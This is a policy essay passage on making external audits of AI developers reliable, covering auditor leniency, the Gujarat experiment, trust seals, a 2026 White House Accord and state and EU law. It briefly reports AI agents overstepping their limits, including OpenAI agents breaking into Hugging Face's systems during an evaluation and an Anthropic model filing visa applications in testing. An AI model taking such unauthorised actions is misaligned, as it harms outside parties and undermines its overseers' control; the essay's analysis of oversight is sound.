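An auditor who gives a client a failing result may lose next year's fee. A company that expects trouble can ask several audit firms how they would treat a known problem, then hire the most lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* how such shopping corrupts a market. A reputation for leniency attracts clients, so audit firms can profit from acquiring one. A firm that has agreed on the result beforehand can also skip the testing and charge less than an honest competitor.

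An auditor can be biased without taking a bribe or even noticing the bias. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. They also cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

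Working for free removes only part of a reviewer's conflict of interest. The reviewers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face were unpaid, but OpenAI decided whether to invite them back. An evaluator that hopes to examine the next model still has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly outside audit. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But the plants hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

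Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, random assignment put 233 under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
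- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

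The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better firms signing up. Some false reporting continued, though. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports probably changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest plants because a bad report was more likely to have consequences there. The regulator seldom threatened mild offenders with closure, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70%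 of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap in pollution, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes because every treated plant got all of them, though reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The study lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than much of what an AI auditor examines. A second team can easily count the accounts that can copy a model's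 weights, but it would struggle to re-measure how seriously managers take security.

### How much a pass is worth

In the earlier example, a buyer has 100 AI vendors, 60 of which limit who can copy model weights. If an auditor examines all 100, passes those 60 and wrongly passes 10% of the other 40, then 64 vendors pass, 60 of them correctly. The buyer can be 94% confident that a vendor that passed limits copying. If the auditor wrongly passes half of the 40, 80 vendors pass and confidence falls to 75%, compared with 68% from the vendors' signed statements.

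The Gujarat figures give a rough idea of how often real auditors make this mistake. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were actually above the limit, and auditors wrongly reported 29% of all readings as below it. If they never made the opposite error, they passed about 65% of the readings that should have failed. The same calculation for the new system gives about 14%.

| Who vouches for the vendor | Deficient vendors that get a pass | Buyer's confidence in a pass |
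|---|---|---|
| The vendor, by signing a form | 70% | 68% |
| An auditor as lenient as Gujarat's under the old system | 65% | 70% |
| An auditor who wrongly passes half | 50% | 75% |
| An auditor as strict as Gujarat's under the new system | 14% | 91% |
| An auditor who wrongly passes one in ten | 10% | 94% |

An external audit can therefore be almost no more reliable than the company's own attestation. No published study appears to have measured how often security audits wrongly pass AI companies, so a buyer can't tell which row applies.

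Shopping for auditors can make a pass less reliable even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor wrongly passes only 10% of deficient vendors, and a vendor that fails can quietly try another. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, 27% of deficient vendors will have a pass after three tries, and the buyer's confidence in a pass drops from 94% to 85%. After ten tries, 65% will have one and confidence drops to 70%, the same as in Gujarat under the old system. Few vendors would pay for ten audits, but a vendor that already knows which firm is lenient needs only one. Buyers should ask whether a vendor started any other audits in the period and how they turned out.

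### When a seal is a bad sign

In these examples, the most lenient auditor possible would leave the buyer at 60%, where it started. A certificate can leave the buyer worse off than that if it attracts less trustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, and found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

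Edelman studied about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) counted as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The gap remained after he accounted for a site's popularity and type. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail in more ways than a simple page.

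The explanation is adverse selection, as with the pledges that attract companies with something to hide. Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to show that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But he found that about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

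TRUSTe did little to keep bad sites out. It relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments, charged up to $7,999 a year, and earned nothing by turning a site away. Edelman found a report of TRUSTe revoking only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

Edelman suggests that visitors are slow to learn to ignore such a seal, so later members benefited from the good name of the first ones. By SiteAdvisor's later tests, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its members in January 2006. This comparison is rough because the tests measured how the early members behaved years later.

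TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. That doesn't answer the point, since a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify a high proportion of bad sites if enough of them apply. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor tested things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But he is probably right that visitors took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, whatever the rules covered.

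A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample were untrustworthy, although the numbers are too small to establish that its members were more trustworthy than average. It had issued just 631 certificates, had a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

### What a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate covers

A customer who asks an AI vendor for outside evidence will often receive a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The vendor sets the scope of the ISO certificate. It also strongly influences the scope of the SOC 2 report, because it writes the system description that the accountant examines. A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

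Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article for companies that buy from such vendors, suggests asking which systems the report covers and which it "carves out", when the testing took place, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. A SOC 2 report should state its scope and when the testing took place, but the auditor's independence is much harder to judge from the report.

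### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of producing worthless security reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations covered SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. Delve allegedly fabricated evidence and sent its customers to audit firms that approved whatever they received.

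The accusers, who call themselves DeepDelver, say they are former customers who compared notes. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports that they worked from a leaked spreadsheet and found 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors. They also alleged that drafts contained test procedures and conclusions before any auditor had done the work. DeepDelver also claims in *Delve* that the company hosted public pages listing security measures that nobody had implemented.

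Delve's founders deny the allegations. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes them calling the reports a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. They attributed the reports to a malicious actor rather than a whistleblower. According to the blog Development Corporate, Delve said it only provided templates to auditors, and Accorp, an audit firm that the accusers named, denied any affiliation with Delve. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered customers free new audits from a different network of auditors. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

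Accountants reuse standard paragraphs, so templates could explain much of the repeated wording, but not a conclusion written before the test, if that is what happened. A customer with only one of the 494 reports could not have noticed that it matched the others. Only somebody who sees many reports can spot this kind of problem, which is a good argument for having an overseer collect them.

The case also shows that customers may do little to restrain a lenient auditor. A start-up needs the report quickly to close a sale, and the buyer's purchasing department needs a document for its files. Neither gains anything in the short term from a strict auditor. According to Mondaq, the alleged conduct is probably not the norm, but there is no way to tell how widespread it is. One way to find out would be to re-test a random sample of companies with clean reports, as the engineering colleges did in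 Gujarat.

### Taking the choice away from the client

The Gujarat package has the best evidence behind it, and Duflo and colleagues argue that its parts depend on one another. If nobody re-checks the work, auditors can take a higher fee without changing how they audit. If clients still choose their auditors, lenient auditors will still win business. A randomly assigned auditor will skimp on testing if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

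Something similar could work for frontier AI. A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one for each developer, and pay them from a fund that all the developers pay into. The main recommendations from Brundage and colleagues are more modest. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and contracts to include standard terms that prevent shopping. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

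Drawing a new auditor every year would waste a lot of effort, because an auditor may need months to understand how a developer's systems fit together. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Three years seems reasonable. Developers would also object to opening their systems to a firm they hadn't chosen. They could be allowed to refuse a firm for a stated reason, such as its work for a competitor, if someone else judges whether the reason is good.

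The re-checks might be easier to adapt than the lottery. In one method, from a theoretical paper by Rahman that Duflo and colleagues cite, the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. With the agreement of one or two executives at a developer, an overseer could add an account that can copy the weights but shouldn't be able to, with a dummy file in place of the real weights. If the auditor misses the account, the overseer learns of a failure that wouldn't appear in any audit report. Repeating this across many audits would give an estimate of how often auditors pass a deficient company, which is the number the buyer in the earlier example needs.

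### Accreditation, oversight and lawsuits

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with several tiers and specialities. This would keep out firms that don't know how to test an AI developer. It wouldn't do much about leniency, judging by Gujarat, where the auditors who reported false readings were all certified. Gujarat also barred auditors from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, but that didn't prevent the problem either.

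Cooling-off periods are meant to stop an auditor from going easy on a future employer. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, so that someone leaving a developer would also have to wait before auditing. But former employees of AI developers are among the few people who know where copies of the weights tend to end up, and the wait would keep them from using that knowledge as auditors. A two-year ban on auditing only one's former employer would deal with the obvious conflict and still let that person audit other developers, though those developers might object because they want to protect their secrets.

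Accreditation is more useful if someone can take it away. Brundage and colleagues' model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. It inspects audit firms and can censure them, fine them or restrict whom they audit. According to NASBA, the association of US state accountancy boards, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's rules, standards and budget. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the conflict of interest remains despite the board's supervision.

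An overseer also depends on continued political support. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) reported in April that enforcement against auditors was stalling in the United States. A new board for AI auditors would be more likely to lose political support, since it would supervise a handful of small organisations that the public had barely heard of.

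Lawsuits can fill some of the gap. In March 2026, after a six-year case, Deloitte agreed to finalise a $34 million payment to shareholders of the energy company Scana over its audits related to an abandoned nuclear project. In another case, hedge-fund investors won about $9 million from the accounting firm BDO, which is appealing. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes when they fail to take reasonable care. TRUSTe, which issued trust seals, told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications at all.

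Liability suits AI auditing less well than financial auditing. Investors can measure their losses in dollars, but people harmed by a stolen model may never learn where it came from. A small non-profit evaluator couldn't pay a $34 million judgment, so the threat of one might drive it out of auditing without doing much to improve its work. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, without leaving cases where nobody is liable. This is sensible if established practice is demanding, but AI auditing doesn't have much established practice yet.

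### Too few people to do the work

Random assignment only works if there are enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, but frontier AI has too few. METR has already reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, some of them more than once, so random assignment would change very little if it kept selecting METR.

Duflo and colleagues note that reputation matters more in a market with only a few auditors, because a well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal. They add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without a regulator. Having so few auditors also makes their independence harder to judge, because an evaluator that works with every developer depends on the goodwill of the whole industry.

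Brundage and colleagues call for the number of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, and suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract to cover the skills they lack. The two seals show how this could go wrong, since most websites chose the lenient certifier over the strict one, which had a backlog.

The shortage should be less severe for security than for tests of what models can do. Penetration testers and security auditors routinely check who can copy a file, whether an approval step works and whether anyone answers an alarm. There are many more of them than people who can assess whether a model is deceiving its developer. An overseer could start its lottery with the claim about model weights, using security firms that have no other business with the developer.

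## How pledges become audits and law

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies promised at the White House that each would hire an external auditor, although no law required it. The promise could lead to compulsory audits, or it could convince legislators that they needn't require them. Which happens depends largely on whether regulators, customers, courts and legislatures hold the companies to it.

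### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named after the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. All these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 White House commitments. Ten other companies that signed in 2023, including Microsoft and Amazon, are not on the new list.

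The text is one page long and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that companies "should" put four layers of controls in place, and that it "may make sense to codify" them in law later.

The Accord initially had no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by the broadcaster CNA. The table combines those dates with Infosecurity Magazine's description of the four layers.

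| Layer | What it is for | First deadline | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour; keeping them from hacking other systems | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards are, and whether all six companies share them |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that someone fixes problems | Team formed by 31 December 2026 | How independent the team is of the people it checks |
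| External auditor or evaluator | Assessing whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Criteria, access, and who sees the report |
| Independent board committee | Receiving reports from the other layers and seeing that someone fixes problems | First review by 31 January 2027 | What happens if nobody fixes them |

The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably test. There is no date for completing an audit, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, so the board committee may hold its first review before the auditor has tested anything. An auditor hired early could reject wording that is too vague to test. But if it helps write the standards, it will later have to judge work that is partly its own.

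The deadline for the board is also less firm than the others. The companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January, whereas they "committed" to having the minimum standards by then. The Accord provides no penalty for missing any of these dates.

The third layer allows either an auditor or an evaluator, and an evaluator doesn't necessarily check a company's claims. However, the wording requires the outsider to assess whether the company's controls work, so a test of the model alone shouldn't count. The company could still choose to have only its strongest controls assessed, because nothing in the Accord gives the auditor the right to select them.

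The Accord covers one part of security well. Its first layer is meant to stop models from breaking into other people's systems, which several signatories' models had done earlier in the year. But the layers, as Infosecurity Magazine and several law firms summarise them, don't include protecting model weights from theft, although the 2023 pledge did. An auditor hired under the Accord could therefore cover the full agreed scope without checking who can copy the weights.

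The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they agree on a common minimum, it would be the first security baseline that most leading American developers had agreed to have audited. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A standards body or government agency could write the minimum with less legal risk.

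### The task force behind the deadlines

The "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force, is a kind of overseer for the Accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, would head it. Clayton also runs a working group on the Accord with the national cyber director, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Another member is building a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

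Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Its leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Yet the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability".

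Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI began when the task force's charter was adopted. The window closes on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the Accord's deadlines. If the companies miss those deadlines, the task force will know before it finishes its work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

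Two of the signatories had already promised outside scrutiny. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, and OpenAI named four organisations about two months later. The third layer of the Accord therefore added little for these two companies. OpenAI might even argue that it has met the deadline for hiring an auditor, because METR is already assessing how OpenAI monitors its agents.

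Embedding places an evaluator inside the company while it makes decisions, an arrangement the Accord doesn't mention. But each company sets the terms, as the dispute over OpenAI's access rules showed, and can end it at any time.

The administration endorsed outside evaluators only after changing its mind about them. Eastland reports that officials distrusted the organisations best placed to do the work because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The administration could change its mind again, which is a reason to put the right to an audit in a contract or a law. Given this history, someone may also try to decide which auditors are politically acceptable, and that would damage auditors' independence just as relying on a client's money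 would.

### From a promise to a deceptive claim

Suppose that in February 2027 one of the companies announces on its website, "An independent auditor has confirmed that our controls stop our models from hacking other systems," but the auditor has only signed a contract and hasn't tested anything. The Accord provides no remedy for this, but consumer-protection law might.

In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and concerns something that would affect their decisions. The invented announcement probably meets the first condition, because it makes a false claim about the present. Saying "We aim to hire an auditor by December" is much safer for the company, because the FTC would have to show something like an intention never to hire one. Much of a pledge's legal force therefore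 comes from what the company later says about having kept it.

The second condition is harder to meet for some kinds of security than for others. A bank that lets an AI agent use its network would care whether the agent might attack a supplier. But someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has little reason to care who can copy its weights, and the developer's lawyers would argue that a false statement about the weights didn't affect anyone's decision.

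The FTC's case against Zoom shows how a false claim can lead to a compulsory audit. In 2020 the FTC alleged that the video-call company had falsely advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants read a call. It said Zoom had kept keys that could have let it read some meetings. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but it had to set up a security programme and have an independent assessor examine the programme every two years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek fines if the company later breaks the settlement order.

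Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson opened an FTC investigation of several leading AI companies into potentially unfair or deceptive practices, and that lawyers expect it to compel documents and testimony from executives. That would give the FTC access that a pledge doesn't give anyone. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force overseeing the Accord, which is considering whether AI companies can be held to account under existing liability laws. The FTC has not yet published a finding from the investigation, which may end without a case.

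Investors may provide another check. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes Anthropic's prospectus for a public share sale, which warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Investors can sue under American securities law over materially false statements in a prospectus. A company that promotes its auditor to customers will have to be more careful about what it tells shareholders than about what it tells customers, and anyone can compare the two sets of statements.

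### Contracts and insurance

A customer can copy the promise into a contract without waiting for a regulator. The contract might require an AI supplier to have an external audit each year, share the auditor's conclusions, and report serious failures within three days, and allow the customer to end the contract if the supplier doesn't comply. The supplier would then owe the customer an audit whatever happens to the Accord.

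Government is the customer with the most leverage. If an agency writes the Accord's layers into a contract, a company that falsely claims to have them risks a case under the False Claims Act. Axios reports that a national security directive has set deadlines for securing and buying AI across the military and intelligence agencies, so agencies may write such terms more often. But civilian agencies no longer have to use a common form for software security, so their requirements may range from an audit to nothing.

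Governments can also use their purchasing power to push against a company's own restrictions. According to an account from Fudan University, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused terms allowing "any lawful use" of its models and insisted on limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later blocked the designation. The dispute was about limits on use rather than security controls, but it shows that a buyer this powerful enforces the promises it wants kept, which may not be the ones the public would choose.

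Contracts protect only the parties that sign them. One evaluation ended with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in that evaluation, so no customer contract would have compensated it. Large suppliers also tend to cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. That may be fair for an outage, but it is tiny compared with the harm a stolen model could do.

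Liability insurance can cover some of the harm a company causes outsiders. The insurer asks about security before it sets a price, and the company can lose its cover if it answers wrongly. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said it used multifactor authentication, but Travelers said it used it only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

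An insurer could ask an AI developer for the auditor's full report instead of a signed form, and charge more if the developer refused. This would work best if insurers could estimate how often a missing control leads to a loss. They have decades of claims for fires and car crashes, but very few for runaway agents and no public ones for the theft of a frontier model's weights. Some insurers would rather exclude AI risks altogether, which would leave them no reason to ask for the report.

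### What a careful developer would do

Someone harmed by an AI company may be able to sue it for negligence. The claimant normally has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. A pledge matters mainly to the second point, because it is evidence of what the industry considers reasonable.

Even before the Accord, a developer could not fully defend its lack of an external auditor by showing that hardly any developer had one. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The Accord makes it easier to argue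 that an external auditor is such a precaution, because six competitors have agreed in writing that a frontier developer should have one. A claimant could even cite the Accord against a developer that never signed it.

A company's own safety policy can help a claimant too. Many courts let a jury consider a broken internal rule as evidence of carelessness, although they don't treat the rule as the legal standard. Unfortunately, a lawyer who expects to see the policy in court will advise the company to promise less.

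The causal link is usually the hardest part to prove. The claimant has to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm, but an audit, for example, might well have missed the flaw. Many American courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between strangers, so someone who loses money because a thief used a stolen model may have no claim even if the developer was plainly careless.

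Duball reports that the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, a class action in San Francisco, accuses OpenAI of violating California's law against unauthorised access to computer data. The plaintiffs also cite the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own. The court hasn't decided, but if the plaintiffs win, developers would have a strong reason to control their agents whether or not they had promised to.

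### State laws in the United States

Statutes are the most direct way to make pledges legally binding. American states have passed several such statutes, but Congress has not passed any. The table shows the status of the state laws in early December 2026, with the European rules for comparison.

| Law | Status | Duty closest to a pledge | Does it require an outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
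| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Submit to independent review | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New auditor laws signed in autumn 2026 | Rules for the auditors themselves | They deal with who may audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Keep models and their infrastructure secure | Outside evaluation of models in most cases, for companies that sign the code |

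SB 53 is the clearest example of a pledge becoming law. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, which is very close to what companies promised the White House in 2023. A developer may not make materially false statements about following its framework, so the state's attorney general can challenge its self-attestation in court without having to show that a consumer relied on it.

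The company still decides how strict its framework is. It can also weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot drop a promise silently. Outside assessment remains optional, though the company must disclose the extent to which it uses outside assessors.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The theft of a model's weights counts as one if it results in death or bodily injury. If nobody has been hurt yet, the theft doesn't clearly trigger a report, although that is when a warning would be most useful.

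New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. An office with its own staff is more likely to read the frameworks than an attorney general who handles a whole state's legal business.

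The penalties in both states are small. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. In the earlier model, a company would install a control it had promised only if the expected penalty exceeded $6 million. A single $3 million fine wouldn't be enough even if discovery were certain. Several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit by the state would embarrass the company, but the fines alone won't make expensive security worth its cost.

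Illinois has gone furthest, requiring annual independent audits from 2028, and Crowell & Moring singles it out among the states for requiring safety audits. The date leaves time to train auditors, which is sensible given how few there are. The first compulsory audit will come more than a year after the six companies were due to hire auditors voluntarily. If the Accord works, Illinois will have auditors with some experience, but if those voluntary audits turn out to be lenient, the auditors may continue the lenient practices in Illinois.

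California has started by regulating auditors. Crowell & Moring reported in October 2026 that the state had just adopted laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. That description fits SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to join a state register and given the public a way to report their misconduct. These laws begin the accreditation that auditing needs, but a client could still choose the most lenient auditor on a register.

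SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits for injury. That defence would probably have persuaded more companies to seek certification than a fine would. But it would also have made a lenient certifier much more valuable to a careless company. Such a defence is safe only if someone other than the developer chooses the certifier and re-checks the certifier's work.

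The state laws may not last in their present form. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a December 2025 presidential order that set up a process for identifying state AI rules the administration may challenge and linked that process to federal grants. A month later, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge such laws. A developer can't count on a court striking down SB 53, but may hesitate to spend heavily on preparing for audits in 2028.

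### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. "Adequate" is hardly more precise than "appropriately secure" in the 2023 pledge, so the EU had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, on how to meet the requirement.

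No company has to sign the code, but one that does can use it to show that it meets the Act. A company that refuses has the same duties and must prove in another way that it meets them. Staying out of the Accord, by contrast, leaves a company with no duties to meet. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which roughly matches the goal of RAND's SL3. In most cases, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but a company that searches for evaluators and finds none may proceed without them. This exception is understandable when evaluators are so scarce, but it gives companies that don't want to be evaluated an incentive to search less thoroughly.

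The possible fines are much larger. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. In the same model as before, a $600 million fine would make the control worth its cost if the chance of paying it were just over 1%. Actual fines are likely to be well below the maximum. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026, so nobody knows yet how it will use that power.

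### Preparing for law or avoiding it

California provides the strongest evidence that pledges prepare the way for law. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature noted that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Companies had shown that publishing frameworks was feasible, and the legislature extended the practice to those that were slower or less willing. Such a law would have been harder to write in 2022, when there were no frameworks to copy.

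Some companies describe their pledges in these terms. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, OpenAI cites the White House commitments to argue that many "building blocks" of a safety framework already exist. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI also proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws. After signing the Accord, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Crowell & Moring finds many of the Accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes independent evaluation.

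The timing of the audits fits this account less well, because legislators proposed them before companies pledged to do them. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, six companies promised a less definite version of the same thing.

The evidence that pledges help companies avoid law comes mainly from Washington. Eastland describes the Accord as an effort, made a few weeks before an election, to sidestep new government rules. More than seven in ten voters in that election told pollsters they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. Duball calls the Accord a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes.

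The same thing had happened in June, on a smaller scale. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an order asked companies to give the government 30 days to review new models, down from 90 in an earlier version. Politico called this the industry's latest victory in its push to avoid heavier oversight. In August, officials told a handful of companies that they wouldn't publish the framework for these reviews, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Some in the industry worried that other developers wouldn't join a scheme they knew so little about. Legislators also can't copy an unpublished framework the way California's legislators copied the published ones.

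A company's intentions are difficult to prove. A developer might sincerely want a law, expect Congress not to pass one, and sign a pledge because it is better than nothing. Ferguson suspects a different motive, and has warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for rules that would keep out smaller competitors. In his view, whether a company supports or opposes regulation doesn't prove whether it is acting in good faith.

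The EU and several US states have adopted binding rules since the 2023 pledge, and some of those rules reflect its contents. No comparable federal law has followed, even though the White House organised the pledge. Legislatures that wanted a law used the companies' promises as a draft, while an administration in Washington that didn't want one could offer the promises instead.

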